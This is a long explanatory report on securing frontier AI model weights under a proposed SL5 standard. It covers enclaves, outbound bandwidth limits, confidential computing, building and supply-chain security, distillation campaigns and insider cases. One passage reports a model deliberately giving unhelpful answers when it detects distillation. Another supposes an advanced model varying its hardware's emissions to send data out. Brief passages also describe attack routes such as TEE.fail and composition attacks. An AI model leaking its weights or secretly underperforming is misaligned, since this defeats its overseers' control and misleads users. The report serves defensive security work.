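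Only software on an approved list may run in an enclave. The developer tests each program and adds a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may directly join two enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so anything too large to send at that speed, such as a full copy of the weights, has to travel on an encrypted drive.

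In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, but they do not settle the question.

### One research job and one inference request

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model on medical questions bought from a supplier. The questions first arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Software screens them for content designed to corrupt a model, and a person checks whatever the software flags.

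The researcher writes the training code on the outer network and tries it on a less sensitive model. The draft allows code to run there without full human review, provided it runs in a confined machine with few privileges. Once the code works, the developer tests and signs it and sends it into the enclave, where the AI chips check the signature before running it. Only the results leave the enclave, while the fine-tuned weights stay inside. At one megabit per second, 50 megabytes of scores and charts would take about seven minutes to transfer.

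If the code fails on the large model, the researcher can't open a session in the enclave and fix it, because the draft prohibits interactive coding there. Every correction has to go through testing and signing again. This slows work considerably in a field where people often change a line and rerun an experiment many times a day. Exporting 500 gigabytes of measurements of the model's internal workings would take 46 days, so the analysis of large datasets has to run inside the enclave too.

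An employee, or an AI agent doing research, sends an inference request across the outer network to the enclave's interface. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, the whole text is about 84 kilobytes at four bytes per token, but the enclave can remove the reasoning and send out only the 4-kilobyte answer. If the answer contains code for an experiment, the code runs in a confined machine outside the enclave. Staff who monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble would have to run their software inside the enclave.

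### A hard limit on outgoing data

A limit on how much data can leave the enclave works even if nobody notices the theft. An attacker may be able to switch off software that raises an alarm or blocks a transfer, but a physical limit, such as a cable that can carry only so much data, stays in force even after the attacker has taken over every computer in the enclave. It also covers data hidden in legitimate traffic, for example in the wording of the model's answers.

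Copying weights of *S* bytes over a connection limited to *R* bits per second takes at least 8*S*/*R* seconds. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second.

A thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND advises assuming that a usable copy is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the times to less than two days and 18.5 days. A developer should therefore set the limit so that stealing the smallest useful copy takes at least as long as the model will stay valuable. If open models catch up in about four months, stealing a 200-gigabyte copy should take at least that long, which means a limit of about 150 kilobits per second.

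RAND proposed limits at three of its levels. The table applies them to a two-terabyte model.

| Level | Limit | Average rate | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code | 5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 | 5 per cent a year, across all connections | 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |
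| SL5 | 50 gigabytes a month, by any route, from a completely isolated network | 152 kilobits per second | 40 months | 4 months |

For a model of this size, the SL5 figure is looser than the SL4 one. The two are equal only for a 12-terabyte model. However, the SL5 limit also counts drives and paper documents, and several people have to approve anything that leaves. RAND said that setting the SL4 threshold accurately needed more research, and the SL5 draft leaves developers to choose a number based on the size of the model and the threat.

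### Why the limit suits research better than a public product

If 2,000 employees each request 100 answers a day, at 4 kilobytes per answer, the answers total 800 megabytes a day, or an average of 74 kilobits per second. A limit of 150 kilobits per second would allow about twice that, though answers might arrive slowly at busy times. The smallest useful copy would still take four months to steal, and a thief using most of the spare capacity would slow the service enough for people to complain.

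If the same model served 100 million people who each requested ten answers a day, the answers would total 4 terabytes a day, or about 370 megabits per second. A link that fast could carry the complete two-terabyte model out in 12 hours. No bandwidth limit both serves the public and protects the weights. The draft's network contains no systems that the public can reach.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. A developer whose weights are not much larger has to use other controls.

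Automated research, the draft's main use case, may not meet the condition either. If 10,000 AI agents each produce 50 tokens a second, they generate 16 megabits per second, more than 100 times the limit in the example. Raising the limit to that rate would let a thief take the 200-gigabyte copy in 28 hours. Keeping the lower limit would mean holding about 99 per cent of the agents' text in the enclave.

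The draft suggests reducing the traffic by removing the reasoning, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave. The strongest model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. Each option has a drawback. For example, the weaker models may carry out the plan badly, and every system moved inside adds software to an area that is supposed to contain as little as possible.

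### The experts' dispute over output limits

RAND reported that the experts it interviewed in 2024 disagreed about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

The two sides can both be right about how much a limit on outbound data disrupts work, because the effect depends on the system. A limit that 2,000 employees barely notice would shut down a public service. A developer can settle the question for its own network by measuring how much data its staff and agents need to send out.

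The effectiveness of a bandwidth limit is harder to judge. An attacker could copy the weights slowly over months, compress them to shorten the transfer, or carry them out on a physical drive. The limit also does not protect algorithmic insights, which are small enough to send quickly. RAND added that the approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model would pass through a one-megabit-per-second link in less than two days.

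These objections show that the limit has to cover every route and reflect the size of the smallest dangerous model, but they don't show that a limit that meets both conditions would fail. For a large model used only inside the company, the supporters have the better argument, because few other measures still work once the attacker controls the computers.

### Training across several sites

Nobody has worked out how to train one model across several enclaves under these rules. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different data and repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, called gradients. Without compression, one set of gradients can be about as large as the weights. Sending two terabytes of gradients through a one-megabit-per-second link would take 185 days, and training needs many thousands of these exchanges.

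A courier is much faster. Delivering a drive with two terabytes every 24 hours moves as much data as a connection of 185 megabits per second. But if each training step takes ten seconds, two sites would go through 8,640 steps between deliveries, and their copies of the model would drift apart.

Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, running reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at several sites and exchanging gradients on physical drives once a day. They acknowledge that the rule might make distributed training infeasible, and they would welcome evidence that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state, since that could change the requirement. Until such evidence exists, a developer that plans to train under SL5 has to fit the whole run into one building or accept a weaker standard for that model.

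The drives are also a risk because each one may contain a complete copy of the weights. Their protection depends on the encryption and on keeping the key away from the courier. RAND's 2024 version of SL5 was stricter, limiting ordinary storage devices that left the isolated network to at most 1% of the weights' size, which is 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Only a special sealed device could carry the weights themselves.

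### Keeping the weights secret inside the machine

Encryption protects weights on a drive or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the main processor and operating system (together called the host) may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping data encrypted and hidden from the rest of the machine while a protected part of the hardware processes it.

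The protection starts with a hardware root of trust, a component containing a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. When the chip starts up, it records which firmware it loaded and signs the record with a protected key. The chip can then use the signed record to prove to another machine what it is and what it is running, a process called attestation. A developer's key server can check the record and release the key to the weights only if the chip is genuine and its software is on the approved list.

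Under the SL5 draft, the chip must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring access. The host can't override this, even with administrator rights. Because a large model runs on many chips, the chips also identify each other and encrypt the data they exchange.

Attestation proves which program is running, but an approved program with a flaw can still leak the weights. RAND therefore set conditions for using the technology at SL4: the hardware must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must never leave the protected area, and that area may run only code that reviewers have checked and that outputs nothing except the model's response.

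The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among all the priorities for the field, with contributions from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society.

### What current AI chips lack

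Thiergart and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, commercial AI chips fell short of SL5 in several ways. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore undermine the AI chip's protection too. The draft calls for the AI chip to isolate its memory and verify its code by itself.

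Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to stop. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed inexpensive equipment between a server's memory and its processor and recovered secret keys from up-to-date machines, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the key server may then send it the weights. The attack requires physical access to a server, but SL5 defenses have to account for bribed technicians and tampered deliveries. A developer that uses current chips therefore has to rely on guards, locked racks and inspections to prevent physical attacks.

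A compromised host may also be able to combine approved operations in a harmful way, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, one operation copies a block of memory to a new location, and another sends the contents of that location out as a result. Both have legitimate uses and valid signatures, but a host that controls their order could use them to export the weights piece by piece.

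The draft describes two promising defences. In one, the chip's firmware accepts only approved sequences of operations, as in a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC. In the other, the developer merges many small operations into a few large ones and verifies that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. Developers can implement the second without waiting for chip makers, but it may make their software more complex. It is not yet known whether either method can handle training and interpretability research, where the operations change often.

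### A sealed module for the weights

RAND's more ambitious proposal is a tamper-proof module that holds the weights and never releases them. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. Such a device can sign a document with its key, but nobody, including the device's owner, can take the key out.

A module for AI would accept a prompt and return an answer. It might also accept fine-tuning data, but only within strict limits, because a thief who could freely choose how the module measures errors might be able to work out the weights from the results. RAND wanted the hardware to enforce these limits, so that a stolen signing key would not be enough to bypass them, and it wanted a state-of-the-art tamper-proof casing. A developer could train the model on an isolated network, load the weights into modules there, and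 serve customers only through the modules.

The module would have no function that outputs the weights, so a public service could send out as many answers as its customers wanted, which an output limit would not allow. An insider with full access to the building could not copy the weights unless the casing or the interface failed.

However, RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Unlike a tiny cryptographic key, a frontier model takes up terabytes spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. Designers would have to decide how modules can share weights safely, how a developer can add more modules when demand rises, and how to stop answers and gradients from revealing the weights. Gekker and colleagues ranked the module eighth in importance and said the field still had to design and build it.

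Inference is an easier place to start than training. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed pilot facilities that would run models but not carry out their main training. They would test whether the new chips and modules work under realistic demand, and could take in a model whose need for SL5 became clear only after it was trained. The pilots would not, however, solve the problem of training across multiple sites.

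### Copying a model through its outputs

None of these measures stops customers from using a model's answers to train another model. Even the limit of 150 kilobits per second would let out about 400 million tokens of text a day. A developer that uses its strongest model only internally avoids most of this risk, but one that sells access has to protect the model's answers as well as its weights.

Distillation is less direct than model extraction, which aims to recover the weights themselves. Anyone copying a model this way needs their own chips and engineers to train the imitation, and the result may be weaker than the original, but the method can still be very effective. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, was 40 per cent smaller than the Google model it imitated but achieved 97 per cent of that model's performance, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026).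 Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Most of the detailed figures on unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. In February 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to one of the companies, MiniMax. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

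The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted up to August, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relays the figures. Anthropic named seven Chinese companies, including the four below.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Method, according to Anthropic |
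|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude; used replayed sessions to extract reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Redirected requests from people using its models through other companies' tools |
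| Zhipu | June and July | Over 3.4 million | Rotated through fraudulent accounts and cleaned up the reasoning it collected |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). In it, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two totals can't be added. Part of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

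On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA made similar accusations, saying that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The published numbers count requests and don't establish this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the numbers also don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

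Limiting each account's usage provides little protection by itself. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 150 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 20,000 accounts, and Anthropic had already found a single reseller network running more than that at once. Such networks mix the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers and replace any account that Anthropic closes.

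To detect attempts to copy its models, Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It exchanges technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened identity checks on the account types that copiers abuse most often, including education and start-up accounts.

Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for copying a model. Techzine reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 detects a distillation attempt, it hides how it reached its answer and is deliberately unhelpful. RAND suggested adding small random changes to outputs, which mainly makes extraction harder. With all such methods, a legitimate customer whose work resembles distillation may get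 worse answers without knowing why.

These defences have had some effect, though copiers have found ways around them. Moonshot got past protections designed to hide Claude's reasoning. Zhipu first tried to copy the Fable model's cybersecurity skills, then gave up and moved to the older Opus 4.6, which was easier to copy, Infobae reports. A developer that protects only its newest model can therefore expect copiers to move to the next best one it still sells.

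## Securing buildings, hardware and suppliers

A weight enclave protects little if an intruder can reach its racks, or if someone altered its chips before delivery. The SL5 draft therefore also sets rules for the building and the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues base the building rules partly on ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material.

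### What a top-secret room adds to a data centre

The walls, floor and ceiling of the secure area form one continuous barrier, and the ducts, pipes and cables that cross it must not leave a gap. Soundproofing stops people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft allows a window only where a safety code requires one, and the window must not open and must block radio and optical signals. People enter and leave through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following a colleague in.

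Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever they leave. The longer limit suits papers and removable drives, but staff can't lock a hall of running servers in a container, so a developer should probably plan for five minutes. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about four kilometres in that time, so in practice the guards have to be on site.

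The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment, so researchers working inside can't bring phones or join video calls. All machines connect by cable, and staff remove or disable any radio parts.

Further rules cover leaked signals, a field the US government calls TEMPEST. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and draws varying amounts of power, and a spy can sometimes use these to work out what the equipment is processing. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe a live demonstration in which an attack reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

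The draft's defences are radio shielding around the room, equipment that smooths the power supply, and shielded racks for the weight enclave. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. One reason for the racks is that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

Leaked signals threaten keys more than weights. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to steal weights directly this way, but they redacted their evidence. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers find this hard to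 check because the chip designs are proprietary.

### Red Zones, Black Zones and the main threat

Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an area built to these standards. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, and a building can contain both. A San Francisco office with one terminal on the protected network therefore needs a Red Zone, even if the weights are in another state. A developer can save money by grouping its terminals in a few rooms.

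Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must travel through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary ICD 705 rooms need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft lets developers choose which parts of ICD 705 to apply based on the threat they fear most. The table shows a plausible way to divide the individual requirements by threat, which the draft does not do itself.

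| Measure | Stolen weights and keys | Stolen insights | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundproofing | Little value, since nobody can read terabytes aloud | Essential, since one conversation can reveal a method | Little value |
| Signal shielding | Protects keys | Protects text on screens | Little value |
| Searches | Mainly on exit, for drives | On exit, for notes, though not for what people remember | Mainly on entry, for tools and devices |
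| Guarded power and cooling | Little value | Little value | Essential |
| Spare parts | Little value | Little value | Shorten an outage |

ICD 705 is designed to protect secrets, so it is a weaker guide to preventing sabotage. A transformer outside the building doesn't need to be in a Red Zone because it holds no protected information, but the chips can't run without the power it supplies. A developer that fears sabotage needs a second perimeter around such equipment. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

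### Why these choices come before construction

Many of these requirements affect the floor plan. TEMPEST defences, for example, can require a minimum distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment, which is hard to change once the building is finished. IAPS concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option.

Military engineers have experience with such projects. Dahms and Cartagena report that building to ICD 705 requirements costs much more than conventional construction. They advise confirming the requirements with the authorising official and a certified TEMPEST specialist as soon as possible after awarding the contract.

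A developer should expect mistakes in radio shielding and test it before installing the servers, because commercial builders often get much simpler security measures wrong and are less familiar with shielding. The Security Industry Association (2025) reports that data-centre specifications are frequently recycled from other industries or older sites. As a result, some owners have cameras 18 feet (5.5 metres) up that are supposed to recognise faces, and others open a site before its perimeter security works.

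The SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the finished facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. One reason to bring in an outside tester is that the approver's employer would have to pay for any rebuilding.

The draft's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time, since a three-year building project that starts in January 2027 would not finish until the end of 2029. Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that some components were already on multi-year back-order, so one late part could make a developer miss the target.

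Harris and Harris say data centres probably can't be retrofitted to SL5, but they recommend funding experimental retrofits. A developer can add guards, vestibules and shielded racks to an existing hall, and might be able to build one Red Zone inside it. Site choice, duct layout and continuous shielding are much harder to correct later. A developer that builds for SL5 and turns out not to need it still has a working data centre, and has wasted only the extra cost of security.

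### Checking suppliers and hardware

The draft refers developers to NIST's guide SP 800-161 for most of its hardware supply-chain rules. Developers first list their direct suppliers, recording what each one provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is. They then use contracts to pass the security requirements on to subcontractors, and investigate important suppliers further up the chain.

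To avoid counterfeits, the developer buys from lists of bidders and manufacturers it has already vetted. It also uses several suppliers where it can, although few companies make AI chips. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies need government contracts to use it.

When AI chips arrive, the developer tests a sample to confirm that they block the host from accessing protected memory, produce valid proof of their identity and reject unsigned firmware. Staff also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

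Testing a sample is a good way to find a flaw that every chip shares, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered and the developer tests 500 at random, it has only about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. Even then, the test may miss the alteration, because a hidden backdoor may not affect any of the three functions.

The checks have to cover more than AI chips. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It works even when the server is off. It can also install firmware and control how the server starts (Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST draft, 2026). According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these controllers, so one compromised supplier could affect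 many developers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as strictly as a company's most privileged systems.

Inspections also have to continue after the site opens. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so replacement parts arrive constantly. Frequent failures can hide sabotage, because staff may not be able to tell whether a fault is accidental. Some defective chips produce wrong results without triggering an error.

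No inspection programme can rule out tampering by a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mining to installation. No AI developer can do that, so developers have to assume that some hardware is compromised and rely on measures that would still work, such as the physical limit on data leaving the enclave.

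### Tracing software to its source

A developer also needs to know who wrote its software, where each part came from and who has changed it since. Open-source packages are a known weak point. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious package called torchtriton. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted harmful code in repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, popular sites for sharing code and models.

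A careful developer starts by listing every package a program uses, including the packages those packages need. It approves specific versions, stores copies on its own servers and builds the program from them instead of downloading the latest version each time. It then signs the finished program, although a signature does not prove that the original code was safe.

The developer may have to write replacements for critical software that it can't trust. The draft says the developer should keep the source code, build instructions and tests so that it can maintain the replacements itself.

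AI developers change their software often, so reviewing all of it would slow research. The US military has a process called Iron Bank for approving software packages. Harris and Harris propose extending this kind of review to the libraries that frontier developers use, with enough staff to keep up.

### Screening data from outside

Data can also carry an attack. The SL5 draft treats poisoned training data, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and other inputs designed to mislead a model as malicious code. It requires screening anything a model might read, including test questions, configuration files, images, audio and video. Source code needs screening too, because an attacker could write a file that misleads an AI system reviewing it.

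All of this data stays in the separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People decide whether to release or reject anything the screening software flags. The developer records which version of the software checked each item, so it can rescan the data when the software improves.

Human review takes a lot of time at this scale. If a developer screened a billion documents and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, reviewers would have a million harmless documents to check. At two minutes each, that would take about 19 person-years. The draft therefore allows reviewers to check only a sample, as long as it is large enough to show how well the detector works.

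A bigger weakness is that people review only what the detector has flagged, so a poisoned document that passes the automated check enters the data without human review. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting hostile content is an unsolved research problem, and they are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A later scan may find the document, but a model may already have been trained on it. Until detection improves, a developer should prefer data whose origin it can trace and assume that some poisoned data will get in.

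### How far the Gladstone claims can be checked

Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, claim that a $20,000 sabotage attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. They spent a year on their study and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In November 2024, they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

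One of the former operators estimated that an attacker who already had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, though elsewhere the study gives a range of $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take between six months and a year. The claim rests on these two estimates, and the study does not describe any test of the attack.

Readers can't check the cost because the public version leaves out the component and the method. Harris and Harris also randomised the length of the redactions. They told TIME that the unredacted version had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The repair time is easier to assess, since a developer can ask its suppliers how long they would take to replace each major component.

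Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion overstates the damage, because the attack would disable the site without destroying most of it. If the owner spreads the $2 billion over five years, six months of lost use costs about $200 million, which is still 10,000 times the estimated cost of the attack.

TIME also reports two incidents that Harris and Harris heard about from national security officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have shut down a similar site for months, but the attack failed. TIME does not name the companies or give dates, so outsiders cannot confirm either incident.

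Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. His comment makes theft by a state more plausible but does not confirm the incidents or the cost of sabotage.

A developer can act on the warning without knowing the exact cost. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would stop the least expensive versions of the attack. They recommend bringing in people with experience of such operations while a site is being designed. They also want attacks to be traceable so that the threat of retaliation deters attackers, but this only works if a government is willing to retaliate.

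### What existing standards miss

Data centres already have security standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), for example, assigns protection classes to different spaces and sets levels of access control. In June 2026, the European standards body ETSI added access, data protection and integrity requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

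In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which do not include AI training. The table lists its main concerns.

| Area | Why ordinary standards fall short for AI training |
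|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most of it flows between chips inside the site, where there may be nowhere to inspect it |
| Management systems | A break-in can spread across the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Developers have to trust many components from a small number of suppliers |
| Checkpoints | Each one saved during training is also a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not cope with the data rates, and stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time |
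| Leaked signals | Standards rarely require enough protection outside classified sites |

NIST has begun to fill some of these gaps. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft divides the computing environment into four functional zones, for computing, storage, access and management, which are unrelated to Red and Black Zones. One threat it identifies is that a chip's memory may still hold one customer's data when the next customer uses it.

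The NIST draft offers basic recommendations, including close monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. It excludes controls for the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain, and staff. NIST plans to cover these in related work. The public comment period ended on 25 September.

Developers designing buildings now therefore have to adapt ICD 705 themselves. The SL5 Task Force is working on an AI version, AI705, which it presented at NIST's July workshop. A developer that can't wait for it can reserve space for shielding, a second perimeter, and separate power and cooling, which would be the hardest parts to add later.

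## Vetting and monitoring people

Locks, shielding and isolated networks do little to stop someone whose job requires access. Two recent criminal cases show what this threat looks like to an employer. The Google case is about technical documents and the OpenAI case is about conversations in a meeting room, and neither set of charges concerns model weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential material in May 2022. He pasted text and screenshots from internal pages into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), counted more than 500 files over about a year. A revised indictment in 2025 put the number above 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is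 Linwei Ding?*

The trade secrets Ding stole covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone.

Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, but it did not identify Ding's as suspicious. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed the details the software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. Google also had a system for comparing where employees swiped their badges with where they logged in. While Ding was in China raising money for his own company, an intern swiped Ding's badge in California. The internet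 address of Ding's laptop should have revealed the mismatch, but nobody acted on it.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video without knowing he was in Beijing. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads, although Google had records of them.

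An outside tip about Ding's presentation to investors in Beijing exposed him three weeks later. Google cut off his access to internal pages within an hour, but it did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. The FBI found copies in his personal account. It searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and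 ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, apparently two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications.

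A security sweep found the device, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. Footage from elsewhere in the office allegedly showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly recorded him looking behind the television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that staff also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag containing his wallet and identification.

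If the allegations are true, the company's rule about who could enter the room did not keep Alfozan out. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes his alleged internal searches for meeting rooms and executives' locations, but there is no public sign that these searches raised an alert before the sweep. OpenAI says its own AI models helped identify the employee, but nobody outside the company has confirmed their role.

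OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It is less clear what he may have recorded. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade secrets. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, committed espionage or acted for a foreign government. An engineer can have confidential material on a computer for legitimate reasons, so its presence alone does not show that he stole it.

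Judge Alex Tse had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. At the November hearing he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

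Google confronted Ding as soon as it saw a few uploads, and so revealed what it knew, while OpenAI kept watching the room after finding the recorder and allegedly gained stronger evidence. Waiting is safe only if the suspect can't take anything important in the meantime, so a security team that chooses to wait should first quietly restrict access to its most valuable assets.

### Five sensitivity levels

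The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues describe who falls into the lowest and highest levels and leave the detailed definitions to a separate framework document. The table's roles for SenL-2 to SenL-4 are therefore illustrative.

| Level | Roles | Vetting | Obligations |
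|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with ordinary company access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement that the company monitors its systems |
| SenL-2 | Engineers on less sensitive products | Disclosure form and checks | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Researchers who know important training methods | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
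| SenL-4 | Engineers who maintain the enclave's software | Adds interviews with the person and with referees | Acknowledging the two-person rule; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The private version relies on sources a company can lawfully consult. Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close monitoring of what custodians do on the most restricted systems. A company with 3,000 people on the 18-month schedule would have to rescreen about 2,000 a year, so it would need permanent staff for the work.

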